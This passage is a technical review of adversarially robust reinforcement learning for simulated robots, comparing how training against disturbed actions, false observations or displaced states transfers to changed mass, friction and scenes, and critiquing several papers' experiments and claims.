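The experiments used a modified form of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions such as torques. Ordinary DDPG trains two networks. The actor $\mu$ chooses the action, and the critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The actor's parameters move in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. The modified form, action-robust DDPG, adds a third network $\bar\mu$ for the adversary, whose parameters move in the direction that lowers the estimate. Both players share one critic, which learns the return of the two acting together. After a step with reward $r$ that ends in state $s'$, the critic's target in the probabilistic version is

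$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s', \mu(s')) + \alpha\,Q(s', \bar\mu(s'))\big].$$

In the noisy version, the target is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the blended action. The simulator executes the disturbed action during training, so the agent also experiences its consequences.

Tessler and colleagues proved that a related procedure for the probabilistic version converges to the best robust value when the problem has finitely many states and the calculations are exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, and the proof does not extend to the noisy version. Action-robust DDPG is also limited to deterministic policies, which can be a disadvantage in the noisy version. In the paper's example, there is a single state and the reward is the square of the executed action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that always chooses 1 meets an adversary that always chooses −1, and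 it earns $0.8^2 = 0.64$. An agent that chooses 1 or −1 at random earns at least 0.81 on average, because the adversary can't predict which action it will choose.

They tuned the method on Hopper, a one-legged robot, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three ways of exploring. Each combination had five training runs and 100 test episodes. The tests used no adversary but gave the robot masses it had not had in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could alter its performance drastically. So on Hopper, the probabilistic version, which was designed for sudden pushes, handled changed masses better than the noisy version, which was designed for them. This may be because the noisy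 version is hard to train, since the puck argument assumes that the agent has found a good policy against the worst adversary.

The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for both versions and covered a range of MuJoCo robots. One test replaced the agent's action with a random one with some probability, which is close to the disturbance used in training. The other measured transfer by changing the robot's mass. In most environments, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG in both tests. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the DDPG baseline used the exploration method that worked best for it. The paper plots the returns but doesn't tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The Hopper results are less convincing than the rest, because the authors chose the settings by their performance on changed masses in that environment. The other robots were tested with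 the same settings, without further tuning.

On InvertedPendulum, a cart that balances a pole, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, and that an adversary that takes over one step in ten may be too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all. The type of disturbance probably wasn't the problem, because in the idealised equations above, changing the mass of the cart or the tip is equivalent to changing the motor's force.

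### Better performance without a disturbance

In most environments the action-trained agents also outperformed DDPG when nothing was disturbed, which makes the transfer harder to interpret. An agent that walks better at the normal mass will probably also walk better at 120 per cent of it, even if the extra mass reduces its return as much as it reduces DDPG's. Its advantage over DDPG would then come from better learning in general, and practice against disturbances might have little to do with it.

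Two further experiments by Tessler and colleagues suggest that better learning was at least part of the reason. In the first, the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, so the adversary's interruptions alone apparently made the agent try enough new actions. In the second, they trained agents with the same update rules on data collected without the adversary's interference. The noisy version kept most of its improvement, which suggests that its update rule acts as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The probabilistic version needed both the update rule and the interference.

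Later experiments with stronger learning algorithms did not reproduce the gain. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained agents in the noisy version with SAC (soft actor-critic), which rewards the agent for varying its actions and so explores more than DDPG. The agents' return without disturbances fell markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah when $\alpha = 0.2$, but stayed near that of ordinary SAC when $\alpha = 0.01$.

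*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares both of Tessler's versions with TD3, an improved successor of DDPG. The table gives the undisturbed return first and the return under the paper's strongest action attack second. For Tessler's method, the paper reports whichever version scored higher. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the attack budget was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 elsewhere.

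| Robot | TD3 | TD3 trained with random action noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

Tessler's method lowered the undisturbed return on all four robots, by 87 per cent on Ant and 85 per cent on HalfCheetah. Under attack, it improved the return on Walker2d and Hopper but did worse than no defence on Ant and HalfCheetah. Nie and colleagues were testing a rival method, and they may not have found good settings for Tessler's algorithm, which is known to be sensitive to them. Still, the table and the SAC results together make it likely that the original gain without disturbance came partly from weaknesses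 of DDPG. The case for transfer to changed masses is less affected, because these attacks disturbed only actions.

Nie and colleagues' own method does without an adversary network. It trains a second critic, whose target assumes that the worst perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ will hit every future action:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', \mu(s')+\delta)\Big].$$

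The program searches for the worst $\delta$ with 15 to 20 gradient steps. The policy then maximises a weighted average of the ordinary and pessimistic critics, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. The attack on a finished policy uses a new pessimistic critic, trained for that policy, to choose the perturbations, which comes close to a retrained adversary.

The new method had the highest return in every comparison in the table, with and without an attack, but all the attacks disturbed the actions. The paper gives mismatches between simulation and reality as one reason for wanting robust actions. By the puck argument, a budget of 0.2 would cover a mass of 1.25, but the main experiments do not test whether the agents cope with a heavier robot.

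### Random noise in place of an adversary

Training with random action noise takes less computation than training with an adversary, and Nie and colleagues describe it as a common way to prepare robots for the difference between simulation and reality. But independent noise is a poor substitute for extra mass, as the puck example shows. If the agent pushes at full force for 100 steps, a mass of 1.25 has the same effect as removing 0.2 units of force at every step, or 20 in total. Random noise between −0.2 and 0.2 mostly cancels out, typically adding up to only about 1.2. An adversary with the same limit per step can push in one direction the whole time. A random force that stays constant for a whole episode would also resemble extra mass more closely than independent noise does.

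In the table above, noise raised the return under the strongest attack from 719 to 2130 on Ant but made almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Its effect was just as uneven in a second set of experiments, which used PPO. Under the strongest attack, noise raised the return from 1473 to 1773 on Hopper but lowered it from 1319 to 899 on Walker2d. The pessimistic critic reached 2575 on Hopper and 1936 on Walker2d. These returns measure protection against disturbed actions, so noise might compare differently when the mass changes.

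### Adjusting the strength of the adversary

Liu and colleagues studied the conflict between normal performance and robustness that they had found with SAC. Training against the strong adversary ($\alpha = 0.2$) lowered the undisturbed return on some robots. But when the mass changed, agents trained against it usually kept a larger share of their return than agents trained against the weak adversary, though this may only be because their undisturbed return was lower to begin with. The undisturbed return also didn't fall steadily as $\alpha$ rose, which makes it hard to find a good fixed value.

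Their method, adaptive adversarial perturbation (A2P), starts with $\alpha = 0.1$ and adjusts it during training. It measures the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's, and compares it with a moving average of recent distances. In the paper's formula, $\alpha$ rises when the two actions are closer than usual and falls when they are further apart, but the accompanying text describes weakening the attack when the actions are close. The adjustment is meant to keep the adversary from overwhelming the agent without training a separate agent for each possible value of $\alpha$.

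Liu and colleagues tested transfer more thoroughly than had been done in 2019. They trained agents on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with five runs each, and varied mass and friction together in 121 combinations per robot, averaging 160 evaluations for each combination. A2P outperformed ordinary SAC and SAC with a fixed adversary on all four robots, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. In normal training, A2P's return was close to that of ordinary SAC, whereas the fixed adversary lowered it. Better learning at the normal mass is therefore a less likely explanation for the gain than it was with DDPG. The results extend the evidence from mass alone to combined changes in mass and friction, and to a stronger learning algorithm. However, they appear only as shaded grids, so the exact size of the gain is again unavailable.

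A2P was also tested under an observation attack on Hopper, in an experiment on how quickly the moving average should adapt. With the chosen setting, the return was 3043 without the attack and 2621 with it. The agent kept 86 per cent of its return, but the paper gives no score for an undefended SAC agent under the same attack. If the attack was weak, an undefended agent might have done just as well, so the result doesn't show whether training on disturbed actions protects against false observations.

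### Forces on the body

An adversary can also push the robot directly instead of interfering with its motors. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary is a second agent that applies forces to chosen parts of the robot's body, and the two agents learn in turn. These forces don't pass through the motors, so they are dynamics perturbations, although Liu and colleagues classify RARL as an action perturbation. Testing a RARL agent on a changed mass therefore measures transfer between two kinds of dynamics perturbation.

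For the cart and pole, *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let the adversary apply a small force to the pole itself, which no change in the cart's motor could reproduce. For the walking and running robots, the adversary pushed the feet, and in two cases the torso as well. Such an adversary can prepare an agent for changes that training against disturbed actions would miss, but someone has to decide where the forces act and how large they may be.

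RARL is also difficult to train, because each agent's learning changes the problem the other is trying to solve. UACER (uncertainty-adaptive critic ensemble) addresses this by giving each agent several critics instead of the usual two. The critics start from different random weights and use different activation functions, so their errors partly cancel when their estimates are averaged. UACER then adds a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation to this average. The multiple starts at 1, which encourages the agent to try actions whose value is uncertain, and shrinks towards zero during training.

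Wu and colleagues compared UACER with ordinary SAC, RARL and three later variants on four simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. At regular intervals they removed the adversary and measured the average return over a range of physical properties such as mass and friction. UACER had the highest average in all four tasks, but the comparison with SAC doesn't isolate the benefit of the adversary because UACER also has more critics. In the component tests, they removed the ensemble, its weighting or its diversity one at a time, but always kept the adversary. An ensemble of critics trained without an adversary would be a more informative control, since better value estimates might help an agent under changed physics even without training against disturbed actions.

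In another test, each finished agent faced a new adversary trained against it. UACER scored higher than RARL on all four tasks: 335 to 107 on the cart and pole, 342 to 258 on Walker, 97 to 14 on Hopper and 313 to 268 on Cheetah. The difference on Cheetah is about the size of the variation between runs, and RARL's result on the cart and pole varied widely, with a reported error of 183 on a mean of 107. The paper labels these errors as standard errors over five runs, but they are probably standard deviations, because a standard error can't exceed the mean when returns cannot be negative.

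Wu and colleagues left SAC out of this test because it trains without an adversary. They could still have trained an adversary against a finished SAC agent, and that undefended agent's score would have shown how much protection the other methods added. Without it, the test only ranks the defended agents against one another.

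## Training against false observations, then changing the dynamics or the scene

Training with disturbed actions can prepare a robot for extra mass because a heavy body acts much like a weak motor. False sensor readings have no such direct counterpart in the robot's physics. An agent trained on them might still cope better with a changed body, because its mistaken decisions put it in awkward positions from which it has to recover. There is less evidence for this than for the benefit of disturbed actions, partly because some methods that resemble observation training disturb the true state instead.

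### An observation attack followed by changed physics

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, tested this transfer directly. Their attack looks for a false observation that leads the agent to a bad action in its true state. For an agent trained with DDPG, which has an actor $\mu$ and a critic $Q$, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of $Q(s,\mu(s))$ with respect to the state $s$.
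2. Move from $s$ against the gradient by a random distance within the budget. This gives a candidate observation $\hat s$, for which the agent would choose the action $\mu(\hat s)$.
3. Use the critic to rate that action in the true state, as $Q(s,\mu(\hat s))$. After many candidates, show the agent the one with the lowest rating.

Pattanaik and colleagues ran experiments on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car), and on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. With observations scaled from 0 to 1, the budget was 0.03 on Hopper and 0.05 on HalfCheetah. They trained each defended agent normally at first, then under attack. The undefended agents trained for the same total number of steps, so extra training can't explain any difference.

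They then varied physical parameters such as the cart's mass, the pole's length and the car's engine power, averaging 100 episodes over four random seeds for each combination. The attacked agents had higher returns over a wide range of parameters in all four tasks. The results appear only as colour maps, so the size of the gain is unclear. In Mountain Car, the gain was largest where the engine had barely enough power. No agent reached the goal with a weaker engine, and the undefended agent also reached it easily with a stronger one.

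The attacked agents also did better with the default parameters, so some of the apparent transfer may come from better learning in general, as in the early experiments on disturbed actions.

### Smoother policies or more varied experience

Training on false observations could plausibly help with changed physics in two ways. First, it could make the policy smoother. An agent that learns to react similarly to similar observations might also react sensibly in the slightly unfamiliar states that a heavier body produces. The Lipschitz bound from the linear problem limits how much false observations can harm such a policy, but it doesn't cover extra mass. Second, it could improve coverage, because a deceived agent acts badly, reaches states it would normally avoid, and learns what to do there. Pattanaik and colleagues favour coverage, since they describe the attack as a direct way to sample the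 worst episodes.

The state that the training code stores affects which explanation can apply. DDPG learns from stored records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the code stores the true state with the mistaken action, the actor never learns from a false observation, and the attack is only an unusual form of exploration. If it stores the false state, the agent also learns how to act when its sensors are wrong, which could make the policy smoother. Pattanaik and colleagues do not specify which state they stored.

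One way to separate the explanations would be to attack one group of agents only while they collect data and another only during the updates. Tessler and colleagues ran a partial version of this test for disturbed actions, but Pattanaik and colleagues did not run one for observations. Some later methods leave data collection undisturbed, so they are useful for comparison.

### Displacing the next state

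Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that a heavier torso or a slippery floor affects the future only by changing the next state. Their method therefore needs no list of possible masses or frictions. It assumes that the next state may be anywhere within $\epsilon$ of where the normal simulator puts it, and prepares the agent for the worst case. The critic's target becomes

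$$r + \gamma \min_{\|s'-s_{t+1}\|_\infty \le \epsilon} U(s'), \qquad U(s) = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}[Q(s,a)].$$

Searching for the worst $s'$ at every update takes a lot of computation, so they treat $U$ as a straight slope within the small ball. The minimum is then approximately

$$U(s_{t+1}) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla U(s_{t+1})\|_1.$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes, because the adversary can shift each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts the agent. The policy learns to maximise the same penalised value.

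One step with the undefended trolley agent from the linear problem shows the calculation. Its gain is 0.5, and without discounting, its total future cost from a deviation $s$ is $1.5625s^2$. When the trolley is at 2, the agent acts with −1 and the next state is 0.8. The cost of this step is $2^2 + 1.25\times 1^2 = 5.25$ and the future cost is $1.5625\times 0.8^2 = 1$, so the ordinary target is −6.25. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst next state is 0.9, where the future cost is 1.27, so the target falls to −6.52. The slope of $U$ at 0.8 is −2.5, so the approximation subtracts 0.25 from the ordinary target and gives −6.50, close to the exact −6.52.

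The approximation is less reliable for a robot that can fall. Kuang and colleagues derive their target from a robust MDP in which the Wasserstein distance limits the change in dynamics. In its simplest form, this distance is the average amount by which the outcomes move, so an adversary could leave the robot alone nine times out of ten and push it by $10\epsilon$ on the tenth. If a push of that size knocks the robot over, checking only the states within $\epsilon$ misses the fall. The derivation rules this out by assuming that $U$ is convex. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later uses the same displacement of next states for agents that learn from recorded data.

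### Why a displaced state differs from a false observation

The ball around the next state looks exactly like the ball of false observations in the state-adversarial MDP, but the two adversaries solve different problems:

$$\text{displaced state: } \min_{s'\in B(s)} \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}[Q(s',a)], \qquad \text{false observation: } \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}[Q(s,a)].$$

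Only the first adversary changes the state in which the action takes effect.

Suppose the trolley is at 0.8 and its sensor reads 0.9. The agent acts with −0.45 instead of −0.40, which raises its future cost only from 1 to 1.007. Moving the trolley itself to 0.9 raises the cost to 1.27, an increase nearly 40 times as large. For a deterministic policy, the slope of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ explains the difference:

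$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\pi'(s).$$

A displacement changes the value through both terms, while a false observation changes it only through the second. If the agent chooses the best action, $\partial Q/\partial a$ is zero, so a small sensor error barely changes the value.

Training for one of these disturbances can make an agent worse at handling the other. In the trolley's equation, displacing the next state is the same as adding a disturbance to the action, so the earlier conflict between the action specialist and the observation specialist applies here too. The observation specialist loses nothing from a wrong reading, but it loses 0.89 when its trolley is moved from 0.8 to 0.9. A successful test of Kuang's method is therefore not evidence that observation training transfers to changed dynamics.

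The same formula shows a weakness in the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues. The attack can't change the true state, but its gradient contains both terms, so it may push the observation in a direction that isn't the most harmful.

### Testing displaced-state training under changed mass and friction

Kuang and colleagues added their penalty to SAC and collected training data in the normal, undisturbed simulator. They chose $\epsilon = 0.005$ by a search on Hopper and used it for every robot. The agents were more robust than ordinary SAC agents to changes in mass and friction. In most tasks they also had higher returns than SAC agents trained with the probabilistic action adversary of Tessler and colleagues. Those adversarially trained agents lost performance in the normal simulator on several robots. The results again appear only in plots, where each point averages 160 episodes over five training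 runs.

Another comparison used domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws a physical parameter at random during training. Agents trained with random masses did poorly when the friction changed, and those trained with random friction did poorly when the mass changed. Robustness can therefore fail to transfer even between two kinds of dynamics perturbation. The displaced-state agents coped with both changes without having trained on either.

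Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues at Amazon and New York University reached similar results with a learned adversary. Their 2021 workshop paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, describes the method as attacking both the observations and the dynamics. In its equations, however, the adversary adds a displacement $\delta$ to the next state inside the critic's target, and both the policy and the critic receive $s'+\delta$. This displaces the true state, as Kuang's method does, and the policy's own update uses undisturbed states. The experiments therefore don't show what attacking the observations alone would have achieved.

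Across ten training runs, the adversary widened the range of masses and frictions that agents could handle on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with little loss of normal performance. It did not help on HalfCheetah or Humanoid. A simple adversary whose displacement was a linear function of the state and action gave more consistent gains than random noise or displacements along the critic's gradient. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the gradient often leads to states where the critic is wrong, which may not be bad for the agent. The attack by Pattanaik and colleagues and the penalty by Kuang and colleagues both depend on such gradients.

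A later test of Kuang's penalty was much less favourable. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty with PPO, scaling mass and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times their normal values in 121 combinations. For each distance from the normal values, it reported the average return in the worst combination. On Ant, the penalty lowered this return at every distance and for all five values of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the return was 6112 in the normal simulator and 3545 at the edge of the grid, compared with 6340 and 4005 for ordinary PPO. Results on the cart and pole were mixed. The penalty may work better with SAC than with PPO, but the original gains don't hold for every learning algorithm.

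Chen and colleagues' method uses ten gradient steps to search for the worst next state and also trains the critic to be less steep. On Ant, with $\epsilon = 0.003$, it beat PPO by 645 points in the normal simulator but only by 219 at the edge of the grid, so most of its advantage was present before the simulator changed.

In their experiments with a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, the method made the robot's policy 7 to 28 per cent less steep than PPO's, depending on the strength of the critic's penalty. Yet under the largest simulated changes in mass and friction, PPO had a trotting return of 12.4, while the four smoother policies had returns between 10.8 and 12.0. In a bounding gait, PPO had a return of 9.0, one smoother policy had 9.1 and the rest had between 3.1 and 6.8. Chen and colleagues note that a smoother policy need not be robust to changed dynamics.

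Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for this kind of robustness. Deliberately leading the agent into unusual states seems unnecessary, since Kuang and colleagues improved robustness with undisturbed data. But neither result explains why the agents of Pattanaik and colleagues improved.

### Moving objects in a kitchen

Robots also encounter scenes that differ from those in training, such as a table on which someone has left an object. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. A single policy controlled both cooks. Before the game began, an adversary could make up to three changes, each of which placed an onion or a dish on an empty counter or put onions in an empty pot. These changes altered the true initial state, which the agent observed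 correctly, and the rules of the game stayed the same.

Wang and Liu tested an observation-robust agent, which they trained with RADIAL. This method computes bounds on the network's outputs over all small changes to the input and penalises cases in which a worse action could rank above a better one. The table gives average scores over six kitchen layouts. "Varied starts" means ordinary reinforcement learning from many initial arrangements of objects. BAT (boosted adversarial training), which Wang and Liu propose, uses the same arrangements but first teaches the agent by imitation to keep working in the altered kitchens, because an agent that never serves soup has no reward to learn from.

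| Agent | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL scored higher under attack than the undefended agent in five of the six layouts, so some robustness did transfer. The gain was less than a fifth of BAT's, and RADIAL lowered the normal score by a third. Wang and Liu conclude that methods like RADIAL are unsuitable for this problem. Even this small gain is somewhat surprising, though, because RADIAL prepared the agent for input changes of up to 1/255, whereas a new onion on a counter presumably switches part of the input from 0 to 1.

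Varied starts worked, which suggests that experience with many arrangements matters more here than resistance to tiny input changes. Consistent with this, agents trained with a range of partners withstood the attack better than agents trained only with themselves.

### Other changes to the image

Transfer can fail even when the training and test disturbances both affect only the observations. Ezgi Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN, the Atari method that Zhang and colleagues based on their state-adversarial MDP. SA-DDQN penalises the network when a small change to the image could alter the preferred action.

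In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest image changes that would alter an agent's preferred action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. Fourier analysis splits each change into high frequencies, which capture fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies, which capture broad patterns such as an overall change in brightness. The changes that fooled SA-DDQN agents lay at lower frequencies than those that fooled ordinary agents. This suggests that the training shifted the agents' sensitivity towards broad changes, although the analysis did not measure how such changes affect their scores.

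Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, then tested agents under changed brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, altered perspective and compression artefacts. The comparison also included RADIAL. Korkmaz measured the share of the possible loss in score that each agent suffered, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to the game's minimum score.

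In the tabulated results for BankHeist and Pong, every agent lost nearly all of its possible score under almost every change. Korkmaz chose the strengths of the changes from tests on ordinary agents, and at those strengths the results can't be used to rank the agents. The one large difference favours adversarial training. Under blur in BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.003 of its possible score, while the ordinary agent lost 0.983 and the RADIAL agent 0.985. This fits the Fourier analysis because blur removes fine detail, but compression artefacts do too, and the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.96 under those.

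The claim that ordinary agents are more robust depends on a second set of tests, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 ruined the adversarially trained agent's performance but hardly affected the ordinary agent's. If these numbers refer to the usual 256 levels of brightness, as the other settings suggest, even the smallest shift was about three times the one-level change that SA-DDQN trains against. Failing on changes larger than those used in training doesn't contradict the method's guarantees. But the ordinary agent handled the same shifts without any such training, so the adversarial training appears to have done harm in this case.

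Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust policies is too broad, given the result for blur and the small number of games. The experiments also don't include agents trained specifically on changes in brightness or blur for comparison. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion by citing the 2023 results, so it adds no independent support.

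## A direct cross-test of action attacks and observation attacks

The trolley needed a high gain to handle disturbed actions and a low gain to handle false observations, so preparing for one disturbance did not help with the other. A neural policy is far more flexible than a single gain and might handle both. Erdem and Üre (2025) tested this directly in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some agents against action attacks and others against observation attacks, then tested each group against the other attack. They also trained agents against both attacks at once.

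### Two attacks in one game

The formal model is the action and state-adversarial MDP, or ASA-MDP. At each step the adversary sees the true state $s_t$ and outputs two perturbations, $\bar a^s_t$ for the observation and $\bar a^a_t$ for the action, with every component between −1 and 1. The agent sees a false observation $\tilde s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment receives $\tilde a_t$:

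$$\tilde s_t = s_t\,(1+\kappa\,\bar a^s_t), \qquad \tilde a_t = a_t + \eta\,\bar a^a_t.$$

The attack budgets are $\kappa$ for observations and $\eta$ for actions. With $\kappa = 0.05$, a reading of 0.8 can appear as anything from 0.76 to 0.84. With $\eta = 0.05$, if the agent commands a torque of 0.5, the joint receives between 0.45 and 0.55. Setting $\kappa$ to zero leaves a pure action attack, and setting $\eta$ to zero leaves a pure observation attack.

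Erdem and Üre model the observation attack on a sensor with a scaling error, so it multiplies each reading and can't alter a reading of zero or change the sign of any reading. It therefore differs from the ball that Zhang and colleagues used, and $\kappa$ doesn't convert into their $\epsilon$. The action attack is modelled on a false signal in the motor command, so it adds to the command. Unlike the blend of Tessler and colleagues, it doesn't first scale down the agent's own command. It is mild at small budgets, since an agent that commands full torque under $\eta = 0.05$ still gets at least 95 per cent of it.

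The test uses three tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. In PendulumSwingup, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. In FingerSpin, a robotic finger keeps a free hinge turning. In CheetahRun, a cheetah runs as fast as it can. Returns in all three range from 0 to about 1000.

The action-trained agents, called NR-PPO, are trained with a PPO version of Tessler's noisy method. The observation-trained agents are trained with ATLA and PPO. Both methods train the agent and the adversary in turn. Erdem and Üre trained agents at five budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, with five random seeds per budget. They tested the agent with the median performance and averaged its return over 20 episodes.

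### Swapping the adversaries

Erdem and Üre tested each specialist, at each of its five training budgets, against the other family's adversary at five test budgets, which gives 25 combinations per task in each direction. They report that performance fell in most combinations and show the changes as coloured grids. *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations* (Erdem, 2025), a doctoral thesis that grew out of the same work, contains the same grids. The table below gives the range of values in each grid, assuming that the grid's title names the attack used in the test. A value of −50% means that the agent scored half as much as the specialist for that attack.

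| Task | Observation-trained agents under action attack | Action-trained agents under observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| PendulumSwingup | −16% to +72% | −83% to +220% |
| FingerSpin | −51% to +28% | −99% to +422% |
| CheetahRun | −14% to 0% | mostly −94% to −30% |

The paper describes the baseline inconsistently. The caption gives the specialist's score, as the table does, but the text gives the agent's own score against the adversary it trained with. The caption fits the numbers better. On CheetahRun, strong observation attacks lowered the observation-trained agents' scores well below 900. If those scores were the baseline, the agents should show gains under mild action attacks, but the grid shows almost none.

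Action training left agents badly exposed to false observations. On CheetahRun, action-trained agents lost at least 30 per cent in 22 of the 25 combinations. On FingerSpin, they lost between 10 and 99 per cent in 23 of the 25. The other two combinations showed huge gains, but these reflect the specialist's low score more than transfer. No agent can score much above 1000, so a gain of 422 per cent is possible only if the specialist scored less than 200. The gains on PendulumSwingup probably have the same cause.

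In the other direction, the losses of observation-trained agents under action attack look small, especially on CheetahRun. This does not show that observation training protects against action attacks, because the attacks hardly lowered any agent's score on that task. In Erdem's grid of agents under action attack, the undefended agent and all the action specialists scored between about 827 and 925, even at the largest budget. An observation-trained agent that scored 14 per cent less than a specialist got 800 at most, which is lower than the undefended agent's worst result. So in at least one combination, observation training seems to have made the agent slightly worse at handling disturbed actions.

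The grids of swapped adversaries contain no undefended agent, so they don't measure transfer directly. They show only that agents trained against the wrong attack usually do worse than agents trained against the right one. Erdem's heading for this result, "No transferability of robustness", is therefore too strong. There is good evidence that training against action attacks is a poor substitute for training against observation attacks. The evidence for the reverse is weak, because action attacks did little damage on two of the three tasks.

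The asymmetry fits the earlier bound from the slope of the policy. If all readings lie between −1 and 1, an observation attack with budget $\kappa$ can do no more harm than an action attack with budget $L\kappa$. When observation attacks do far more damage than action attacks of the same nominal size, $L$ is probably well above 1, so the policy turns a small sensor error into a larger torque error.

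"The same nominal size" also means very little here, because a budget of 0.05 is a 5 per cent scaling error for observations and a twentieth of full torque for actions. Erdem and Üre acknowledge that the two have no common metric and leave the problem to future work. If they had raised $\eta$ until the action attack hurt the undefended agent as much as false observations did, the observation-trained agents would probably have lost more too, and the table might look less lopsided.

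Erdem and Üre write that they are the first to show empirically that robustness to one of these attacks does not imply robustness to the other. This claim is hard to accept as stated. Their literature review covers studies that combined other disturbances, such as false rewards with disturbed actions, or that examined several disturbances one at a time. Neither the paper nor the thesis cites GRAD, an earlier method that used a mixed adversary, and Sun and colleagues warned in 2021 that agents robust to observation attacks may fail under action attacks. Their systematic testing of each specialist against the other's attack, over a whole grid of budgets, may well be new.

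### Why a naive mixed adversary favours observations

If neither specialist copes with both attacks, the obvious remedy is to train against both. The simplest mixed adversary is a single network that outputs one list, the observation perturbations followed by the action perturbations. Erdem and Üre call the agents trained against it N-HYBRID-PPO. They found that this adversary attacks mainly the observations, so the agent gets little training against disturbed actions.

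The imbalance has to come from the learning process, because the two budgets are separate. A strong observation attack does not reduce the action budget, and a perfect adversary would use both as well as it could. Erdem and Üre attribute the imbalance to treating the two outputs as independent, with nothing to regulate the strength of each.

There is probably a simpler reason as well. In their tests on undefended agents, action attacks were among the least harmful, and observation attacks did more harm. Changing the observation part of the adversary's output therefore clearly affects its reward, while the effect of changing the action part is easily lost in the noise. Observations also tend to contain more numbers than actions (17 versus six on Walker2d), which gives the adversary more ways to do harm.

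The proposed method, ASA-PPO, changes the adversary's network. Shared layers process the true state, and then two separate output layers, or heads, produce the observation and action perturbations. The observation head's output also feeds into the action head. If the false observation will make the agent push a joint too hard to the left, the action head can therefore learn to push it further left, whereas an independent output might push right and cancel part of the damage.

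The adversary learns with PPO, which compares how probable an output is under the new and the old version of the network. ASA-PPO computes the logarithm of this probability for each head and takes the average:

$$\log \pi_a(\bar a_t\mid s_t) = \tfrac12\big[\log \pi_a(\bar a^s_t\mid s_t) + \log \pi_a(\bar a^a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

Taken literally, the averaging formula cannot change the balance between the two heads, although Erdem writes that it makes them contribute equally. For a single network with independent outputs, the logarithm of the joint probability is already the sum of the two parts, so averaging only halves both. The thesis also mentions a term that penalises large perturbations, but its equations contain no such term. If ASA-PPO does balance the attacks, the separate heads or the link between them are more likely to be responsible. Removing one component at a time would settle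 this, but neither the paper nor the thesis includes such an experiment.

### Scores under mixed attacks

For the main comparison, Erdem and Üre set both budgets to 0.05 on PendulumSwingup and FingerSpin and to 0.10 on CheetahRun. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, then under the naive mixed adversary, then under the ASA-PPO adversary. A dash means they report no number for that combination.

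| Trained against | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 932.5 / – / – | 930.9 / – / – | 919.2 / – / – |
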